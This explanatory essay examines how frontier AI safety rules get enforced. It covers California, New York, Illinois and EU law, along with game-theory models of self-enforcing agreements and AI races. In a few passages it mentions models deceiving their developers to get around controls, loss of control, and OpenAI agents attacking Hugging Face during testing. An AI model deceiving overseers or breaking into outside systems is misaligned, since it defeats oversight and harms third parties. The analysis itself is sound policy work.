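# Enforcing AI safety rules without a court, an auditor or a registry

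## What courts, auditors and registries do, and which are missing for AI

AI safety rules are the laws, agreements and company policies that limit how developers build, test and release AI systems. The strictest apply to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Some rules are statutes backed by fines, and others are public promises that a company could withdraw. In older fields such as company accounting, institutions help enforce the rules. Courts rule on breaches, auditors check the accounts, and official registers show which companies exist and what they have filed. Governments began to build the equivalents for frontier AI only in 2025 and 2026, and several will not start work until 2027, 2028 or 2029.

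For example, a rule might require a developer to apply its own published safeguards before it releases a model. Frontier developers publish these safeguards in a safety framework, where they set out which risks they test for and what they will do at each level. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to release a model able to carry out serious cyberattacks only with certain monitoring switched on. It releases such a model, and a researcher elsewhere comes to suspect that the monitoring was off. Five jobs must be done before that suspicion can lead to any consequence.

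A registry is an official record of who must follow a rule, which version applies to them, and what they have reported. The researcher needs this record to know that the rule covered this company and, because companies revise their frameworks, which text applied on the day of release. Without a registry, the researcher depends on the company's website or on copies that other people happened to save.

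Someone then has to find out whether the company's own tests put the model over the threshold and whether the monitoring was running. The company holds the test results and server logs that would show this. An auditor, an outside party that checks a company's claims using information the public cannot see, could read them and report that the monitoring started nine days late. Whether that delay broke the promise depends on what the promise meant, and the auditor's opinion on that is not binding.

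An adjudicator, such as a court, tribunal or regulator, decides whether a company broke a rule, and its finding settles the question. The company may argue that its framework required monitoring only for a wider release, or that another safeguard served the same purpose. Without an adjudicator, people can argue over such wording indefinitely. OpenAI and its critics had this kind of argument in 2026 over the release of the GPT-5.3-Codex model.

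Announcing the result matters because customers, investors and other developers cannot react to a breach they never hear about. An adjudicator announces a finding by publishing its decision, and a registry keeps the decision where later customers can look it up. A regulator that closes a case by confidential letter has judged it but has not announced the result.

Finally, someone has to penalize violations. A court can order a fine, and a regulator can keep a product off the market. Auditors and registries have no such power, though a bad entry in a public record can drive away a company's customers.

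A rule is binding if a party has a duty to follow it, even if nobody can make it do so. It is enforceable if someone can establish a breach and penalize it. If a legislature creates a duty but gives nobody access to a developer's logs, the developer can break the law without anyone being able to show it. An enforcement gap is the absence of an adjudicator, an auditor, a registry or a penalty for a given rule. One gap can be enough to make the other mechanisms ineffective. A large fine deters little if nobody can find the facts, and even a thorough audit achieves little when no one has the authority to act on the report.

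The European Union's AI Act bound providers of the most advanced models for a year before the European Commission could enforce it. The Commission explains that providers had to meet their obligations from 2 August 2025, while its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. Until then, it could not investigate, order corrective measures or impose fines, as Soares (2026) notes in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Its AI Office received information and held "technical compliance dialogues" with the companies.

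### The main regimes in December 2026

Three American states have passed frontier AI laws, two of which had not yet taken effect in December 2026. *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Latham & Watkins, compares the three laws by provision. The comparison below sorts them by job instead and adds Europe and the non-statutory arrangements.

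| Regime | Recording the obligation | Finding the facts | Judging | Announcing the result | Imposing a cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary US commitments, including the White House accord of September 2026 | Company websites; the text of the accord | The companies, and outside auditors they agreed to hire by 31 December 2026 | Nobody | Press and watchdog groups, unofficially | Customers and public opinion |
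| California, SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Developer's website; no state register of developers | The developer, by self-report; employees who come forward | A court | The court, if the Attorney General sues | A court: up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Developer's website; disclosure statement every two years | The developer, by self-report to a new state office | A court; the office, for missing or false disclosure statements | The court or the office | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million; $1,000 a day for disclosure failures |
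| Illinois, SB 315 (disclosure from January 2027, framework and audit from January 2028) | Developer's website; yearly disclosure statement; public list of filers | An independent auditor, every year | A court; a state agency, for disclosure failures | The developer, by publishing a redacted audit report; the court | Same amounts as New York |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models (enforceable since August 2026) | Providers' notifications to the Commission | The Commission, with alerts from a scientific panel | The Commission, subject to the EU courts | The Commission | The Commission: up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
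| Agreements between states | Treaty texts and declarations | Each government for itself | Nobody with compulsory authority over AI | Each government | Other governments |

Every regime has some written text, and every statute leads eventually to a court or regulator. Fact-finding is the weak part in the United States. No American frontier AI law in force in December 2026 gives an independent auditor the right to inspect a developer and check whether it followed its framework. Agreements between countries have the added difficulty that one government must verify what happens on another's territory.

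### California's SB 53

The rule about published safeguards is already law in California. Governor Gavin Newsom approved *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) on 29 September 2025, and it took effect at the start of 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its heaviest duties fall on "large" frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year.

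The legislature left the choice of safeguards to the companies. A large developer must write, publish, implement and comply with its own framework. The framework has to address ten topics, including the thresholds at which a capability becomes dangerous, the mitigations that follow, the review before release or extensive internal use, and the protection of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft. The duty to comply makes a company's promises legally binding, but the company decides what to promise, and SB 53 sets no minimum for thresholds or mitigations. A developer may also change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. On a plain reading, the published version can therefore be up to a month behind the one in use. A registry would remove this doubt about which version is current.

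A large developer must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of risks from using its models internally, normally every three months. Any frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to that office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

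That last category covers only four kinds of event. The first two are theft of or tampering with model weights, and loss of control of a model, when either results in death or bodily injury. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the statute sets at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Releasing a model without the promised monitoring fits none of these if nobody is hurt, so the developer in the example would have violated its framework, and therefore the law, without owing the state an incident report.

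A large developer that breaks its own framework, fails to publish a required document, fails to report an incident or makes a materially false statement about its compliance faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the Attorney General can bring the case. A bill analysis from the California Legislature lists late amendments that cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and removed assessments of internal models from public disclosure. For a company just over the $500 million revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue, and it is a far smaller share for the leading developers.

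Critics focus on verification. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts independent audits with earlier laws, which rely on developers to write their own documents and report their own compliance. SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it uses third parties to assess risks. Latham & Watkins similarly call this requirement a "self-described policy commitment" rather than an audit mandate.

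The law's defenders see its design as deliberate. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report by Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues (2026), describes an approach in which companies, which hold much of the technical expertise, design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. On this view, SB 53 exists largely to produce evidence for later policy. That is a reasonable account of its purpose, but the statute gives the government few means of checking what companies disclose. The Office of Emergency Services must review incident reports from developers and may review those from the public, but SB 53 gives it no power to inspect a company or test a model. The Attorney General keeps the office's general investigative powers but needs a reason to use them, most likely an employee's tip. *Trust but Verify* concludes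 that California will need to strengthen its evaluation and assessment capacity and make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

California also records and publishes little. It keeps no list of the developers that SB 53 covers. Under the statute, the Department of Technology is to consider whether anyone other than a developer could verify that the developer is covered, in recommendations due by 1 January 2027. From the same date, the Office of Emergency Services must publish yearly reports on incidents, but the information in them must be anonymised and aggregated. The original incident reports are exempt from public records requests, so a customer will need another source to find out which company had an incident.

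### California's verifiers and its register of auditors

California returned to the problem in 2026 with two laws, which Newsom signed on 9 September (StateScoop, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026).

Under California's SB 813, the state designates private bodies, called independent verification organisations, as competent to assess the risks of AI systems. The chaptered text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set the application requirements, the designation criteria and the procedures for suspending or removing an organisation. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) describes that date as the deadline for certifying the organisations, but the text does not require any to be designated by then. The agency must consider technical expertise,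 conflicts of interest and independence from the company under assessment when setting the criteria. That company may pay the verifier at market rates, but the payment may not depend on the result.

Under SB 813, nobody has to engage a verification organisation or undergo an audit as a condition of developing or deploying AI in California, and failure to meet a standard under the bill does not create liability on its own. Its one legal incentive is mild, because in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under a recognised standard is relevant but not conclusive evidence. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls it a voluntary framework.

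Earlier drafts of SB 813 were more ambitious. BSA, a trade association of software companies, welcomed amendments of 24 August that removed a proposed California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission, dropped state-written minimum and advanced safety standards, and made clear that verification was optional. It still thought a California-only scheme was premature. An essay published in August 2026 says that the bill had failed, but that claim is out of date, because legislators passed the bill without the commission.

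The companion law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the Government Operations Agency must open a public AI Auditor Registry by 1 January 2029. From that day, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered AI audit without registering. (SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law.) The public will be able to report an auditor's misconduct, and the agency can investigate, remove the auditor from the registry and refer the matter to the Attorney General. An early version of the bill was stricter and started in 2027. It barred an auditor from taking a job with an audited company for 12 months after the audit. The digest of the final version mentions a ban on seeking or accepting such a job only while the audit is going on.

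From 2029, the registry will let outsiders look up who is allowed to audit an AI company in California. They still won't be able to look up which developers SB 53 covers or which version of a framework applied on a given day. Neither law requires a frontier developer to have its compliance with its framework audited.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act copies most of SB 53 and adds a standing office to receive developers' filings. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) contains the same duty to publish a framework and comply with it, except that the developer must describe its approach "in detail". It shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours and places the new office inside the Department of Financial Services. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) summarizes the dates, filing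 requirements and penalties. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to file a disclosure statement giving their names, addresses and, if privately held, their main owners, and renew it every two years or when ownership changes. The office may write further reporting rules, and it can fine a developer $1,000 a day for failing to file or for leaving false information uncorrected. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first breach of the framework and up to $3 million for later breaches. New York will therefore have the beginnings of a registry but no auditor.

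The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, is the first American law to require independent audits of frontier developers. A large developer must hire a third party every year to check its compliance, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. Neither side may hold a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of the developer's published documents, but the developer can require on-site review and restrict copying and note-taking. The auditor must report whether the developer "substantially complied" and describe any material deviations.

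Illinois comes closer than the other states to filling all five places. From January 2027 a state agency will publish a list of the large developers that have filed yearly disclosure statements. From 2028 an auditor could find that the monitoring in the example was off and report this as a material deviation. The developer would then have 30 days to publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report. The Attorney General could then sue, and a court could decide the case and impose a penalty within the same limits as in New York. But a yearly audit may find a lapse many months after the release. The developer redacts the report, and the agency and the Attorney General are entitled only to the redacted version. The developer also chooses the auditor, and Latham & Watkins expect the pool to be small at first because financial auditors tend to lack AI safety expertise and safety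 researchers tend to lack audit experience. The first compulsory audits in Illinois will begin a year before California's register of auditors opens.

### The European Union

The EU has given most of these jobs to the European Commission. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission, acting through its AI Office, can request information and documents from providers of general-purpose models, obtain access to the models for evaluation, require corrective measures and impose fines, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) summarises. It can also restrict a model's access to the European market. The Commission can fine a provider just for refusing a request for information, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models*. This helps fact-finding because a company cannot protect itself by withholding its logs. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual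 turnover, whichever is higher. A provider with €20 billion in turnover could therefore be fined up to €600 million, whereas California's limit is $1 million per violation.

A scientific panel of independent experts can prompt the Commission to act. The Next Web reports that the panel was set up on 1 June 2026 with 60 members, at least 80 percent of them from the EU and its associated European states and no more than three from any one country. When a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level, the panel can issue a "qualified alert" that lets the Commission use its investigative powers. A third of the members can also ask the Commission to demand documents from a provider. The panel thus gives outside experts an official way to raise suspicions, which SB 53 offers mainly to employees.

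Capacity may be the tighter limit. In a report cited by Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the organisation Pour Demain judged the AI Office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that amendments to the AI Act postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or credit decisions, to 2 December 2027, and the rules for high-risk systems built into regulated products to 2 August 2028. The amendments also ban, from 2 December 2026, systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material. They do not delay the Commission's powers over general-purpose models. The Commission can also use other laws. In January 2026, before those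 powers took effect, it opened an investigation of the social network X under the Digital Services Act over sexualised images linked to X's Grok tool.

Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers a model that a company is still testing internally. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. The question became pressing in 2026 after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers read the exemption as putting internal testing outside the European Commission's reach. But the Commission says a provider must report a model in the most advanced class while it is still in development, so at least one duty begins before release. A test in which an agent breaks into another company's systems is also hard to describe as confined to the laboratory.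 The disagreement matters little for a rule about safeguards before release, because the release itself brings the model under the Act. It could, however, decide whether the Commission can act on harm that a model does before anyone outside the company is allowed to use it.

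## Checking whether a rule can enforce itself

A rule is self-enforcing when all parties follow it because each would lose more by breaking it than it would gain. *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements* (Telser, 1980) states that a party stops cooperating if and only if its immediate gain from stopping exceeds the expected present value of its gains from continuing. In a book chapter of the same title, Telser (1987) adds that the parties judge for themselves whether someone broke the agreement, and that the injured side can do nothing about a violation except end the relationship. Nobody estimates damages or decides whether the violation was an accident. Developers that sign voluntary commitments are in much the same position, so anyone relying on such a commitment should first check whether the signatories would lose more by breaking it than they would gain.

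### The incentive condition

Take the developer that promised to release a model capable of serious cyberattacks only with monitoring switched on. Suppose it gains g, once, by skipping the monitoring. With probability p, people who would react learn of the breach, and the developer then loses ℓ in every later period. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much the developer values the next period relative to this one. A loss of ℓ next period counts as δℓ today, the same loss a period later counts as δ²ℓ, and the whole endless series adds up to δℓ/(1 − δ). The developer suffers that loss only if the breach comes to light, so it keeps the rule when

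g ≤ pδℓ / (1 − δ)

The gain g includes the engineering time and computing costs that the developer saves, plus any sales it makes by releasing some weeks before a rival. The loss ℓ is the profit it forgoes each period once customers, partners or other developers treat it as a rule-breaker. The detection probability p is the chance that those people learn of the breach. This is lower than the chance that somebody notices, because an engineer who sees that the monitoring is off may tell no one. δ is higher when the developer is more patient or more confident that it will still need these relationships next year.

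Suppose the developer gains g = 10 by skipping the monitoring and, once caught, loses ℓ = 3 in every later period. With a discount factor of δ = 0.9, that endless loss is worth 27 today. If the probability of detection is p = 0.5, the expected loss is 13.5, which exceeds the gain, so the developer keeps the rule. At p = 0.3 the expected loss is only 8.1, and the developer skips the monitoring. The threshold is p = 10/27, or about 0.37. If one unit is a million dollars, California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation would add at most 0.3 to the 8.1, because the developer pays it only if someone detects the breach. Slow detection also weakens the rule. At p = 0.5, detecting the breach three periods later than assumed reduces the expected loss from 13.5 to about 9.8, slightly less than the gain of 10.

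Now lower δ to 0.7. Even certain detection yields only 7, and the developer breaks the rule knowing that everyone will find out.

A race can push δ that low even if developers are patient. Suppose a developer values the next period at 0.9 but sees a 22 percent chance, in each period, that one company will pull so far ahead that it no longer needs its customers' trust or its rivals' cooperation. A future loss matters only if the race is still on, so the effective discount factor is 0.9 × 0.78, or about 0.7. Better monitoring cannot fix this, because p cannot exceed 1. Someone would have to reduce the gain or increase the loss, for example with a bond that the developer forfeits. The breach may also win the race, in which case g includes part of the prize. Reputation is therefore weakest when a company believes it is close to a decisive lead, which is the situation that worries people most.

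### False alarms and temporary punishment

Outsiders' evidence about safeguards is seldom clean. A researcher may mistake a gap in the logs for missing monitoring. Suppose that in each period a compliant developer faces a probability q of a false alarm, a finding of breach against a party that complied, and that it then suffers the same permanent loss as a real offender. Compliance now only lowers the probability of a finding from p to q, so the difference p − q does the deterring. Good standing is also worth less, because the developer will lose it sooner or later whatever it does. It keeps its standing through each period with probability 1 − q, which cuts the discount factor on future good standing from δ to δ(1 − q). The condition becomes

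g ≤ (p − q)δℓ / (1 − δ(1 − q))

With p = 0.5 and q = 0.1, the right side falls from 13.5 to about 5.7, and the rule fails. The narrower gap between p and q alone would reduce it only to 10.8, and the rule would still hold. Most of the fall comes from the lower future value of good standing, which drops from 27 to about 14 because even a blameless developer can expect a false finding after ten periods on average. With p at 0.5, the rule holds only if q is below about 3 percent.

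Cartels face the same problem. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models how a cartel could sustain its agreement despite this problem. The firms agree to restrict output, but each sees only the market price and its own production, so it cannot tell whether a low price means that another firm overproduced or that demand was weak. The firms agree on a trigger price. When the market price falls below it, they all return to ordinary competition for a fixed number of periods and then resume restricting output.

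In equilibrium, no firm in this model ever cheats. Every firm can work out that a low price reflects weak demand, but they still go through with the price war because each would gain by overproducing if low prices were ignored. The firms therefore lose profit to recurring price wars even though no one has cheated. Green and Porter note that a cartel that chooses its trigger and penalty well gives up some profit in normal times to make the price wars rarer and shorter.

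In the arithmetic above, a longer penalty always deters more, but at p = 0.5 and q = 0.1 no penalty is long enough to make the rule enforce itself. Shortening the penalty helps when permanent punishment deters more than it needs to. If better evidence raises p to 0.9 and cuts q to 0.05, the right side is 15.8 under permanent punishment and about 10.4 under eight periods of punishment, both above the gain of 10. A compliant developer loses its standing for good after 20 periods on average under the permanent penalty, but spends about 71 percent of its time in good standing under the eight-period one. A developer that can regain its standing also has a reason to comply, which a permanently punished developer lacks.

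However, it can be better to demand strong evidence and impose a severe penalty than to act on weaker evidence with a milder one. Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti refined the cartel model in 1986. Pearce's explanation of their result, quoted in the blog post *green porter model and aps1986* (2010), is that punishing more gently over a wider range of outcomes generally loses efficiency, because that range separates good from bad behaviour less well. In the terms used here, lowering the bar for a finding raises q as well as p.

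People may also find it hard to stop punishing and resume cooperating on schedule. *The Role of Information and Monitoring on Collusion*, a laboratory test of Green and Porter's theory, found that permanent price wars fit the data better than temporary ones. Signatories to an informal safety agreement would therefore do well to agree in advance when a penalty will end.

### What a reputation needs

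A company does not automatically have a reputation worth protecting. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, studied firms that promise high quality to customers who cannot judge the product before buying it. To make the information problem as easy as possible, they assumed that customers know which firm made the product, a cheated customer tells all the others at no cost, nobody forgets, and a firm that cheats cannot return to the industry under a new name.

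Firms in this market still cheat if competition has driven the price down to cost, because a firm that earns nothing extra on honest sales loses nothing when its customers leave. To prevent cheating, customers must pay a premium, and the future profit from that premium must be worth more than the one-time gain from passing off cheap goods as good ones. A higher price also makes cheating more lucrative, but Klein and Leffler show that a large enough premium will usually work. At a real interest rate of 5 percent, it works unless the cheating firm could expand its output by more than 20 times. Assets that a firm cannot resell, such as a brand, also help discourage it from cheating.

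For a frontier developer, ℓ is therefore the profit it would lose beyond what its staff and chips could earn elsewhere, not its revenue. A developer that sells access below cost to win market share may have little of this profit now but may expect a great deal later. For safety rules, the prospect of losing customers also protects those customers better than it protects bystanders. In Klein and Leffler's model, customers discover poor quality when they use the product. Customers of an AI model can't tell from using it that the developer has stopped monitoring for other people's cyberattacks, and they may find the model more convenient without the monitoring.

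Other companies can also withdraw cooperation, as merchants did in the best-known historical case. In the eleventh century, traders around the Mediterranean entrusted goods to overseas agents who could easily embezzle them. Greif (1993), in *Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade*, argues that one group, the Maghribi traders, controlled their agents through a coalition whose members shared information and expectations about how to treat a cheat. His earlier article, *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade*, draws on the traders' surviving papers, known as the geniza documents.

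In Greif's account, an agent who cheated one merchant lost the business of all of them, and each merchant had a selfish reason to join the boycott. An agent whom nobody else will hire has less future income to protect, so a merchant would have to pay him more than an agent with a clean record to keep him honest. The mechanism works only if news of cheating reaches every merchant and merchants can easily replace an agent. The second condition looks hard to meet in AI, where a cloud provider that drops a frontier developer loses a very large customer.

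Historians dispute whether the Maghribi traders' coalition existed. In *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*, Edwards and Ogilvie argue that none of the examples offered as evidence shows a coalition, and that the traders enforced agency agreements through the formal legal system and a looser network of trusted associates with no clear membership. Defenders of Greif's account reply that the surviving documents reflect thousands of agency relations but include fewer than six court papers that might concern disputes with agents. The small number of court papers weakens the case that courts enforced the agreements but doesn't rule it out, because the threat of a lawsuit may have kept agents honest. Greif's reasoning about incentives is sound either way, but the Maghribi traders are poor evidence that reputation alone can enforce agreements.

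### Models of AI races

A developer that skips a safeguard in a race saves money and moves faster. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a race between pairs of developers for a large prize. In each round, a developer either pays for precautions or skips them to move faster. If it wins after skipping them, it may suffer a disaster and lose everything. The model is evolutionary, meaning developers tend to copy whichever strategy has been earning more.

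If skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast and the probability of disaster is between about 33 and 78 percent, the unsafe strategy spreads even though developers as a group would do better if they all played safe. Above that range, the safe strategy spreads without intervention. Below it, all developers do better in the model by taking the risk, but the model includes only their own payoffs. Including harm to bystanders would shrink the range of probabilities in which skipping precautions is worthwhile.

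Han and colleagues then let developers promise each other to play safe. A developer that refuses to promise faces no penalty. If a developer promises and cheats, its partner can slow it down, but loses some speed by doing so. When punishing slows the cheat much more than the partner, developers that promise, comply and punish come to dominate much of the troublesome range. When it slows both equally, some developers that promise and then cheat persist. Results are similar when an outside institution does the punishing. The promise is useful because it separates open risk-takers from cheats, but the penalty is still needed to keep the cheats out.

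In this model a developer can always see that its partner cheated, which amounts to p = 1 with no false alarms. *Trust or Check?* (2026) presents a related model in which checking developers is costly for users, and trusting a developer means checking it less often. Behaviour settles into one of three patterns: users reject unsafe AI, users widely adopt unsafe AI, or users widely adopt safe AI. The safe pattern arises only when the penalty for unsafe behaviour exceeds the extra cost of safety and checking costs little enough that users still do it at least occasionally.

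Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two profit-maximising firms that choose how fast to advance while safety research progresses at a fixed, slower speed. When the leading firm's capabilities run ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, so each has a selfish reason to hold back even if nobody would punish it for racing. If the danger is low, however, the firms cannot sustain a safe pace. If it is high, a safe pace is stable and all-out racing is not. In between, both are stable, and which one occurs depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

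Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a firm's internal progress stays hidden until it deploys the model. A firm that breaks the agreement can race until deployment before its rival responds, and it keeps the lead it gains. If safety research advances at half the firms' maximum speed, a six-month lag before deployment gives the firm a lead equal to three months of full-speed work. The gain from a breach therefore grows with the time the breach stays hidden, whereas the simple condition treats that gain, g, as fixed. In the middle range of danger, pacing can last only if the lag is below a certain limit. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for instance through an embedded evaluator such as METR, a research organisation that tests AI models.

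In the middle range, a rule that passes the incentive test can hold but might not. If each firm expects the other to race, its best reply is to race too, even when both would prefer that both pace.

An experiment gives some evidence that expectations matter. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired 338 people recruited online and had them choose between safe and unsafe development over at least five rounds. An unsafe choice paid more immediately and moved the player 1.5 steps instead of one. It also raised the player's chance of losing everything after winning or tying, up to 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

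Players' choices did not differ significantly between a maximum risk of 60 percent and one of 90 percent, though the experimenters had predicted safer play at 90 percent. Players' general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices either, but the rival's last move did. When a player had just played safe and the two were level, an unsafe move by the rival nearly doubled the odds that the player would choose unsafe next. The effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is less certain. Players who were ahead after a safe round chose unsafe less often, but this result was barely significant in one analysis and not significant in another.

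All these findings about rivals and race position came from analyses that the experimenters had not planned in advance, and they cannot show that one move caused the next. The incentives also unusually favoured winning, since a round paid between 0.6 and 2.4 units, the winner's prize was 100, and there was no further business after the race. That resembles a race in which the winner needs no one's cooperation, so the results provide little evidence about companies that expect to keep selling to the same customers. But they suggest that a visible breach by one developer can weaken the others' compliance even when the official risks and penalties stay the same.

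### Known payoffs, few players and a stable future

Nobody outside a company knows g or ℓ precisely, and the company may not either. With ℓ = 3 and δ = 0.9, a gain of 5 requires a detection probability of about 0.19, and a gain of 20 requires 0.74. Above 27, even certain detection is not enough. Calculating the gain at which a rule breaks, then asking whether a developer could plausibly gain that much, is therefore more useful than putting one set of guesses through the formula.

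More elaborate models also call for caution, because their results depend on assumed values. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, analyses an agreement between two rival countries to pause frontier AI. In the main example, each country gets 2.5 from cooperating, 3.2 from a secret advance that succeeds, and 1.0 from an open race, which follows if cheating is caught. Cheating therefore gains a country 0.7 if it succeeds and loses it 1.5 if the other side finds out in time, so a detection probability of about 32 percent is enough to deter it. Gan chose these values for illustration and says there is no evidence on which to base the national stakes behind them. Changing the assumptions can change the result, and doubling the assumed cost of monitoring makes the agreement impossible from the start.

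Even if the numbers were right, a secret advance would still succeed 68 percent of the time at the 32 percent detection threshold. That chance of detection deters a government that calculates as the model assumes. Guarding against a reckless or mistaken government as well would take far better detection than the incentive condition requires.

The AI models above have only two players, so it is obvious whom to blame and who must respond. With more players, both are harder to determine. Green and Porter's firms cannot single out an offender, so they punish the whole industry, themselves included. Developers would do the same if their only answer to a suspected breach were to drop their own safeguards. Klein and Leffler note that when customers cannot tell which firm supplied a bad product, every firm in the industry bears the loss from cheating. An incident that the public blames on "AI" would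 spread the loss in the same way. Even a cheat who is identified may go unpunished, because punishing also hurts the punisher. Han and colleagues include a strategy in which players keep their own promises but leave the punishing to others. If most developers follow it, ℓ is close to zero.

The formula also assumes that next year will look like this year. An agreement with a known last day can fail long before that day. On the last day nobody has future cooperation to lose, so everyone breaks the rule. Since the parties can foresee this, they have no cooperation to protect on the day before either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier day. Signatories can avoid this by renewing the agreement at regular reviews instead of setting an end date.

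An agreement that enforces itself at first can stop doing so as technology improves, even if nobody changes its terms. In Gan's example, computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a secret programme would need less time to catch up with the paused leader. The time needed falls from 12 months at the start to under 6 months two years later, although the visible gap between the countries stays the same. Deterring cheating takes more monitoring when there is less time to respond, and after about 19 months the countries would no longer pay for it. A safety rule that can enforce itself when companies sign it therefore needs checking again whenever computing power, the competitors or the likely prize changes substantially.

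## Writing a rule whose breach outsiders can recognise

A rule that passes the incentive test can still fail if the people who would react to a breach can't recognise one, because the probability of detection is then close to zero. Normally a judge can decide what "reasonable" or "promptly" meant in a particular case. If no court will interpret a rule, its drafter has to settle such questions in advance. One way to test a draft is to imagine a critic and a friend of the company each applying it to the public evidence. If they would disagree about whether the company broke the rule, the draft needs more work.

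### Six drafting choices

A familiar kind of promise is "We will apply adequate safeguards before releasing models with dangerous cyber capabilities." Its drafter has to decide whom it binds, what they must do, what triggers the duty, when they must fulfil it, what evidence they must publish, and who may change the text. Making a breach easier to see usually has drawbacks.

In a rule, "we" could mean a parent company, a subsidiary or a joint venture. Naming the company and adding "and its affiliates" stops the company from escaping the rule by moving a model to a sister company. But a list of names leaves out every developer that refused to sign or did not yet exist. A category, such as all developers that train models above a certain size, includes new developers, but somebody has to find out who belongs to it.

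A rule can state the required act as a standard, such as "adequate safeguards", or as a bright line, such as "monitoring of every request". A standard fits the risk well because it covers dangers the drafter never thought of and becomes more demanding as models improve. However, the company decides what the standard means, as OpenAI did when it called its own framework's wording "ambiguous" in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. Outsiders can check a bright line more easily, but a company can satisfy the monitoring rule and still miss the attacks that matter.

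Gallagher describes a case involving Google in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. She writes for The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks changes to AI companies' policies. Google's framework called for new evaluations whenever an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026 Google released an updated Deep Think mode for Gemini 3 that scored 84.6 percent on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2, against 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. When The Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, Google replied that the mode ran on the older model, so the existing evaluations applied. It later said it had run further evaluations and found the model safe to launch. Most readers would call the jump in score material, but Google had not defined the word. A promise of new evaluations after a rise of 20 percentage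 points on any listed test would have made the threshold clear.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, did set a number. Its framework of August 2025 ruled out deploying a model that lies more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 percent. Anyone could compare the two figures, and xAI had to argue instead that the threshold did not apply to a coding model. Gallagher thinks the exception makes little sense, because the risk of losing control is arguably greater with models that act as agents. The words "whatever the model's purpose" would have ruled it out.

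xAI later released another model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, at 49 percent. A model that lies in 49 percent of test cases is hardly safer than one that lies in 51 percent, but only one of them breaks the rule. A developer can also train a model to do well on a published test without making it more honest elsewhere. A drafter can combine the two forms by setting a numerical minimum and requiring adequate safeguards beyond it. Outsiders will be able to check only the minimum, though, and companies may come to treat it as all they owe.

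The original promise applies once a model has "dangerous cyber capabilities". The company learns about these from its own tests, so it can avoid the duty by testing badly or reading the results generously. Outsiders can check a score from an independent tester, and they can sometimes estimate the computing power used in training. Both are only proxies for danger, and a small model can fall below a threshold and still be good at hacking.

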